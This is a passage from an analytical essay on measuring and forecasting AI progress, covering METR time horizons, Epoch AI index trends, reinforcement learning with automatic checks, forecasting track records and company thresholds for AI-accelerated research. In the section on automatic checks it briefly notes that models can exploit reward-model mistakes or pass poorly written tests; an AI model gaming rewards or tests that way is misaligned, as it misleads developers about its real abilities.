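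p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where p is the model's chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's time horizon, and β a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8. It would complete 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. People therefore can't rely on a model with a one-hour horizon to finish every one-hour task.

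Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (December 2024) and three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). The time horizon therefore doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every four months from o1 to GPT-5. Comparing only GPT-4 with GPT-5 hides this acceleration because it averages the two periods.

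METR's own estimates of the doubling time have also fallen:

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | January 2026 set | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | Newer, harder tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first three estimates come from METR (2026) and the last from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The second and third cover the same period, but the doubling time is a fifth shorter with the newer tasks. The difference could be chance, since the margin of error for the original tasks runs from 129 to 211 days. Still, the change of tasks may explain some of the later fall to 3.6 months.

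Epoch AI looked for a date when each trend changed. Its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster from April 2024. METR's time horizon grew about 40% faster from October 2024. Tests of this kind often find changes that didn't happen, so Epoch AI's later, more thorough analysis is more useful.

### Four measures and eight trends

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index for WeirdML, the set of machine-learning tasks. It built the mathematics index from models' answers to individual questions, including FrontierMath problems and the hardest problems in MATH. It then fitted eight trends to each measure, with t as the time in years:

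| Trend | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for others | Constant within each group |
| Line that may bend | Straight, or with one bend | Changes at most once |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
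| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The researchers judged each trend mainly by its prediction errors over the six months after the fitted data ended. They also checked whether leaving out a model or a short period changed which trend did best.

Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best across the first three measures. The reasoning-model line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Predicting well is better evidence than closely fitting old data, but the researchers chose the split after reasoning models had already pulled ahead, and nobody had used it to forecast the speed-up.

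On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real speed-up.

In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record among reasoning models rose by 14 index points a year, compared with 6 among other models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

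The earlier pace is uncertain. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record was only 126.5 at the end of February 2024. Over the next year, the best score by a model without long reasoning rose to 137.6, a gain of 11 points. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning era. The margin of error on GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130, so the first year may not have been flat. But if the pattern is real, models without long reasoning also sped up, and reasoning alone can't explain the faster rise.

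### Rewards from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces human preferences with an automatic check. Developers collect problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program rewards the attempts that pass, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

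Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds four times. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm GRPO favours attempts with above-average rewards. Here, each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and a stronger base model can learn from harder ones.

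With RLHF, developers have to limit training so the model doesn't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A correct answer key gives the model less to exploit, so developers can usefully train for longer, though a model may still find ways to pass a poorly written test. Automatic checks also let developers train on problems that human raters can't judge.

This training favours long working even if nobody explicitly rewards it. If a model gets more answers right when it checks a step or tries a second approach, those habits become more common. Longer working also uses more computation per answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between reasoning models and others therefore doesn't isolate a single cause.

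To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one way, but the models that set records usually differ in several. Researchers could instead limit a trained model to short answers, for example, or give an untrained one the same amount of computation through repeated attempts.

Developers might also be getting higher scores by increasing their spending on computation per answer at a rate they can't sustain. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation. A reader there proposed checking whether the cost of running the models grows faster than their time horizons. This is a reasonable check because a task that takes a person twice as long can cost twice as much without the model becoming worse value.

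### Did the speed-up begin before reasoning models?

The LessWrong post that fitted a bent line to METR's time horizons tried to identify the cause of the bend from its date. In refits that left out some models, the median date was late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before mid-May. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, about four months later, on 12 September.

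Those dates are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's analysis dated the change in the same measure to October 2024, after the first reasoning models. Leaving out some of the models doesn't account for differences between analysts' methods and data.

A bent line can also place the change too early, because its two halves have to meet. In Epoch AI's later index trends, for example, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line and rises about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line about 0.6 years before its start, in February 2024. If progress jumped in September and then continued at the faster pace, a bent line would have to steepen before September to approximate the jump. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a change in September.

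The post ruled out RLHF because OpenAI had already used it on InstructGPT by early 2022, long before the bend. This argument fails because developers can scale up a technique years after they first use it. If a developer devotes 1% of its training computation to a technique in 2022 and 30% in 2024, most of the effect could come in 2024. The same argument would also rule out written working, the explanation the post leaned towards, because researchers were already prompting models to write out their reasoning in 2022.

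RLHF is a less likely explanation for the speed-up than training with automatic checks. RLHF had little effect on most of GPT-4's benchmark scores, and it trains models to give answers people prefer rather than correct ones, though this evidence doesn't cover models from 2024.

One commenter favored reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the explanation because researchers had published GRPO in 2024. But a publication date doesn't show when OpenAI or Anthropic began to use such methods. Another commenter noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software tasks, which had led people to suspect that Anthropic had used similar training without long written reasoning. Anthropic has not disclosed its method, but if the suspicion is right, such training could explain why some models began improving faster before o1-preview.

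### Higher scores from similar base models

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text after its original training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If benchmark scores rise while loss stays the same, the gain probably comes from later training or from how people use the model.

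*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Epoch AI's September figures put the gap at 18 points instead of 22, which is still about three years of progress at the earlier pace. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison makes a better base model an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning or better fine-tuning examples.

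The same pattern appears over a longer period. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary, notes that the loss had barely changed by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. Over the same three years, the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points. The commentary concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

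OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes their losses harder to compare. Loss is an average per token, and a longer token is harder to predict. If the new tokens held 10% more text on average, a loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.83 on the old ones. In that case, the curve would look flat despite an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

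Reinforcement learning may also have needed a good base model, so the later gain may be due to the two together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the OpenAI post that GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, and that this motivated the work on reasoning models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast open models' scores rise when their base models predict text equally well. With prediction held equal, the index for reasoning models rose 52% as fast as the overall record for open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, about half the pace came from something other than better text prediction. That half may include fine-tuning on answers from stronger models as well as reinforcement learning, and Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to closed models.

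### Faster progress on what?

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. If reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was the main cause, one would expect a smaller speedup in areas where answers are harder to check.

Results on tasks that need judgement fit this explanation, but they don't test it directly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but they may still be improving at it faster than before. Checking this would require scores on the same tasks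 from models released before and after 2024.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a related argument using OpenAI's records of its own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. That is a good reason not to treat METR's figures as forecasts for ordinary work, but four months of data can't show whether progress on real work has sped up since 2024.

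Another explanation is possible because Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both include many software tasks. If newer tests happened to suit newer models, both measures would rise faster without a matching increase in general ability.

Time horizons have also become hard to measure. Lee reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its limit lay. This uncertainty makes the apparent speed-up in early 2026 doubtful, though it doesn't affect the results from 2024.

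### One wave of progress after another

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit S-curves as well as exponential growth. On an S-curve, progress speeds up until the steepest point, then slows and levels off. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025, and its steepest point fell on 6 June 2025.

They also fitted a model with two waves:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

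B is an S-curve for base models, and R is an S-curve for reasoning that applies only to reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two parts are multiplied, reasoning adds more when the base model is better. The fitted curve for base models is steepest in November 2024, and the fitted curve for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. In this account, reasoning kept overall progress going as base models improved more slowly, and avoiding a plateau would require another breakthrough.

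The fit gives only weak support for this. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the time horizon itself, while METR had fitted its exponential to the horizon's logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error for a 200-minute horizon counts as much as a 100% error for a 20-minute one, so the latest models dominate the result. The S-curve was also fitted to minimise this error, which gives it an advantage.

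Ge and colleagues' two-wave model with exponentials instead of S-curves has an error of 2,875, far higher than that of METR's exponential. Yet its formula reduces to METR's if γ₂ is close to zero, so the difference must come from how they fitted the model, not from the shape of the curve. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their account as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

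The single S-curve already looks wrong. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. If that point was June 2025, when the best time horizon was below GPT-5's three hours, the ceiling would be below about six hours. But Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. The two-wave version is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

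The idea of a temporary wave doesn't depend on these fits. Some forum commenters argue that developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their spending. Suppose it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every six months. It would match pretraining after a year, and further growth at that rate would soon require enormous budgets. Progress could then return to its earlier pace, with scores still above the old trend.

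### A different speed-up in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss, which had hardly moved during the first speed-up, began to fall quickly in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a bent line to the 13 models in OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning and written reasoning don't lower this loss, so they can't be the direct cause of the faster fall.

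OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, suggests more specifically that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up and the new slope may not last, though the period since February is too short to tell.

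The faster fall in loss had no clear effect on Epoch AI's index by June 2026. The index record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June, or 15 points a year, the same pace as from September 2024 to December 2025. The better base models may not have reached the public yet, or the index may be too imprecise to show a change over six months. Capability also needn't improve seven times as fast when loss falls seven times as fast.

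AI may have contributed more to research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found an index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

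dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well. That would leave less of the gain for AI-assisted research to explain. Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter, because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

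## How well do these curves predict later scores?

Forecasts of combined scores from many benchmarks have been fairly accurate over a year or two. Forecasts for single benchmarks have been much less reliable, and the largest errors have been underestimates of progress.

An analyst can predict later scores by fitting a trend to past records by date and extending it. This assumes that spending, better methods and new kinds of training will keep raising scores at the same combined pace. The analyst can instead measure how scores have risen with training computation, or with falls in the model's loss, which more computation reduces, and then estimate what a larger model would score. This assumes that developers will build the larger model much as they built the earlier ones. To date that score, the analyst must also forecast when a developer will pay for the model.

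Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds one unit of log-odds, and developers have made such an increase every two years. Both methods then predict a gain of one unit over the next two years. If developers increase computation a hundredfold instead, the forecast by date will be one unit too low, but the forecast based on the computation they actually use will be right. If they increase it tenfold but also discover a better training method, both forecasts will be too low.

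Developers also differ in how much they get out of the same computation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that analysts often fit the relationship to only three to five models from one family, and that it holds only for the way the developer scaled that family. They propose splitting the relationship in two:

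log-odds of a score ≈ β × S + α

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Here C is training computation and S is a model's general capability, calculated from its scores on standard benchmarks. (The full method uses a few such capability numbers per model.) θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all models, so an analyst can estimate β and α from every family at once. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions. But the method requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it can't forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

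### What GPT-3's scores implied for later models

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of benchmark scores from computation in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a few months after GPT-3 appeared. The forecast used the scores of the eight models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same amount of text, which was inefficient, so their sizes were a poor guide to the best score achievable with a given amount of computation. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss and used OpenAI's scaling law to estimate the model size and amount of text needed to reach a lower loss.

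To compare different kinds of task, Finnveden rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and the highest possible score as 100%, as Epoch AI does for WeirdML. The highest possible scores were Finnveden's own guesses. Scores in most of the 11 task categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines when plotted against loss on a logarithmic scale. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, where scores stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose.

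Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves. The straight lines were probably too optimistic above 90%, because progress tends to slow near the ceiling. The S-curves seemed more likely to be too low than too high, because they bend early and the data showed little sign of bending yet.

Finnveden later added three models to the graphs. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* covers Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and a 2023 update covers PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

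| Model | Above the trend | Close to the trend | Below the trend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Sentence completion, pronouns, trivia | On trend |
| PaLM 2 | Similar to PaLM | Similar to PaLM | Similar to PaLM | Near trend |
| GPT-4 | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | Winogrande, DROP | On trend |

The averages are impressive for a forecast based on eight models, but they depend on how much weight each category gets, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-4's average also covers only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, because OpenAI didn't report the rest. Finnveden thought PaLM and GPT-4 should have beaten the trend, since developers had improved their methods in the meantime. By that standard, both models did slightly worse than expected.

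The new models' positions on the graph were also uncertain. Google hadn't published PaLM 2's size, so Finnveden relied on a leak to the press and considered two amounts of computation, one about 3.6 times the other. PaLM 2 was slightly above the trend at the lower amount and slightly below it at the higher one.

The scaling law also changed. In 2022, DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla model showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more text. When Finnveden switched to the new law, the same scores implied faster progress. These comparisons test only whether a model's score fits its computation, not whether anyone could have predicted in 2020 that a model like GPT-4 would arrive in March 2023.

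### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

In a back-test, the analyst forecasts later results using only earlier ones, then compares the forecast with the actual results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with models of 36 sizes, whose training computation varied by a factor of 100,000. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training text, fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores, and used it to predict the stronger models' scores.

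Predictions across a tenfold increase in computation were off by an average of six percentage points for the combined scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The error was larger for predictions further ahead.

An error of that size matters more near the ceiling. If the forecast is 92% and the result is 98%, the model makes only a quarter as many mistakes as expected.

Single tasks were harder to predict than pooled scores, because a sudden rise on one task has little effect on the average of many. The error was below 10% for more than half of the single tasks but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The S-curves still predicted single tasks better than chance or a simple average did.

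Extending the trend, Epoch AI estimated that models would pass human level on BIG-Bench, which it put at 80%, with about 6 × 10²⁵ training calculations, if that computation was used well. It gave a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as many. An error of a few points in the predicted score can therefore mean a large error in the predicted cost and date of the model that reaches a given score.

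### What people forecast

People can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a technique that developers have only just begun to use. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group helped create MATH and MMLU, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the record scores on both at the end of June in each of the next four years.

When the forecasts were made, the record on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual record was 50.3%. The gain in log-odds was also almost four times what they expected, so the error isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points. They had forecast 52% for 2025, and the record came within two points of that three years early. On MMLU they forecast 57.1%, and the record reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance.

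Google's Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematics, set the MATH record on the day of the forecast deadline. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast would have looked far better. A best-so-far curve rises in steps, so how accurate a forecast for a given date looks can depend on whether a model is announced just before or just after that date.

Forecasters also had very little history for MATH, which was only a few months old. They could have seen from older benchmarks that scores can rise quickly on a new test. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the record went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction.

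In the second year, some forecasters did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports records of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU for June 2023. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, had given both results a reasonable chance. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

Besides extending the curve, Steinhardt listed possible improvements, such as larger models, more mathematical training data and better written working, and estimated how many points each would add on MATH. He left out the larger amount of general text that a new model would train on. He also overlooked that a new model might have less training in mathematics than the old one, as happened when a fine-tuned GPT-4 took the record from Minerva. These errors partly cancelled out, so the forecast was more accurate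 than the reasoning behind it.

A separate tournament in 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting events in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to the scores that models went on to reach:

| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
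|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Steinhardt notes that in the first round their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the record Minerva set around the time they answered.

A larger exercise covered 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people to a survey by AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI. They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year:

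| Benchmark | Score at the start | Score after o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

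The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Part of the improvement since 2021 may come from who took part. Most participants had worked on or studied AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to underestimate progress as much as the 2021 forecasters did.

The forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is also less remarkable than it seems, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the record from 2.0% to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who knew about that result and forecast 40% was predicting a further gain of 16 points rather than 38.

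Epoch AI found that some forecasters predicted Cybench scores that were too low because they reasoned only that the tasks seemed hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others guessed too low because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that a January forecast of AI's end-of-2026 time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low in early March.

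### Near the floor and the ceiling

When the best scores on a benchmark are close to zero, a small difference in the data can change a forecast greatly. Suppose the best model solves one of 500 problems in the first year and three in the second, for scores of 0.2% and 0.6%. A straight line through these points reaches 2.6% five years later, while a straight line in log-odds reaches 60%. If the first model had solved two problems instead of one, the log-odds forecast would fall to about 4%.

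Scores can rise quickly from near zero, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, leading models scored below 1% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard harness. The March scores showed that models couldn't yet play the games, but not how close they were to doing so. A forecast would also have had to specify which harness it was for.

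In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because of the revision, but changes to the problems are unlikely to explain most of the 93-point gain.

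With the best score at 97.6%, the next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics. Someone who extends the curve from here will correctly forecast almost no gain in the score, but may miss a large improvement in the models' ability. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has declared the tier saturated.

Forecasters can also misjudge where the ceiling is. On RE-Bench, some forecasts for 2025 were above 1.82, the highest average score that seemed theoretically possible. On SWE-bench Verified, some people expected scores to approach a ceiling of about 90%, but the record stopped at 80.9%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems were the reason, because it had seen 87% of the benchmark's problems solved by at least one model.

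A forecast from a single benchmark is therefore most useful in the middle of the scoring range, where scores rise as models improve. Scores on many benchmarks pass through the middle quickly, which is one reason to forecast a capability index instead.

### A forecast made just before the pace changed

Ho and colleagues tested a forecast that extended their capability index from the start of September 2024, days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They deliberately chose a bad moment for a forecast that assumes a constant pace. A straight line through the leading models' scores slightly underestimated capability over the following year.

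The small error is encouraging, since few changes in AI development have been as large as the arrival of reasoning models. But the researchers estimate that progress sped up in April 2024, so the data up to September already included several months of the faster pace, which would have made the forecast line steeper. The test also covered only one year, and the error from missing a change in pace grows with time. They estimate a pace of 0.352 units a year before the change and 0.689 after it, so a forecast that continued the earlier pace would be too low by about a third of a unit after one year and about one unit after three.

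Even if the pace stays the same, we only have an estimate of it. Ho and colleagues estimate 0.55 units a year over the whole period, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Three years out, forecasts based on the two ends of that interval differ by 0.66 units, more than a year of progress at the central rate.

### GPT-4's year in the lead

A flat stretch in the curve can be as misleading as a steep one. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 had the highest score on its capability index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median lead among the 17 later leaders up to June 2026 was about seven weeks.

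At the start of 2024, the record had stood for most of a year, but the curve soon began to rise faster than it had before. A record that stands that long is therefore weak evidence that progress has stalled.

A large jump can by itself make a best-so-far curve go flat afterwards. Suppose that every other company's best model improves by one unit a month, and one company releases a model that is 12 units ahead of them. If that company releases nothing better, the record will stay flat for a year, although everyone else is improving at the usual pace. To distinguish this from a real plateau, an analyst has to check whether the models below the record are still improving at that pace, and a best-so-far curve leaves those models out.

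Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so counting only clear differences would make several leads longer. The comparison starts with GPT-4 because the index doesn't score models from before 2023. Provisional estimates suggest that none of those earlier models led for as long. The current lead is still running, so its length isn't directly comparable with that of leads that have ended.

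Since 2024, a record that lasted four months would have been unusual. Such a long gap between records would be a reason to look for signs of a slowdown, but one company delaying a release could also cause it.

### Trend breaks as a warning sign

AI companies also use departures from a trend as warnings. In their safety frameworks, they name abilities or events that would require extra precautions. One concern is that AI could automate AI research, which might speed up progress so much that safeguards couldn't keep pace.

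Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare how three companies define that danger:

- Anthropic's threshold, as of April 2026, is a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.
- Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, is the use of a model to make progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
- OpenAI's, from April 2025, is an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

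Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at that pace produces 15 months of progress, one year more than normal. Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal pace for a year also produces one extra year of progress.

To apply the rule, they calculate how fast a company's best models have improved on a capability index:

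r = (new score − old score) / (time between releases)

The threshold is crossed if r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline must come from a fixed period, because if analysts kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise it too and might never trigger the warning.

Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline is the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos didn't cross the threshold, which would have required a gain of about 30 points. Measured against Claude Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before Mythos, the ratio is 3.29, but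 that interval is too short to count.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The two models that define it came out in 2024 and early 2025, and the later one can use long reasoning, so the baseline already includes some of the recent speed-up. With a baseline below about 8.7 points a year, Mythos would have crossed the threshold. On Epoch AI's public index, models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. That figure can't replace the baseline, because Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks, but it shows how much the choice of period could matter. A baseline from two models is also sensitive to errors in their scores, which Anterola and colleagues had to read off a graph.

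Using release dates is another weakness. If Anthropic had held Mythos back for three more months without improving it, the ratio would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.6. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model first became available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may be needed to check that date.

A ratio above five wouldn't show that automated research was responsible, either, because a company might have bought far more computing power, or the index might have gained benchmarks that suit the company's newest model. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power jumped at the same time, and whether models also improved unusually fast at AI research tasks. They add that a large speedup could justify extra precautions whatever its cause, since other risks from AI would grow faster too.

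The warning would also come late. The rule measures gains that a company makes before the new model is available to help with research, so by the time the ratio reaches five, the company already has a better model that can speed up its work further.
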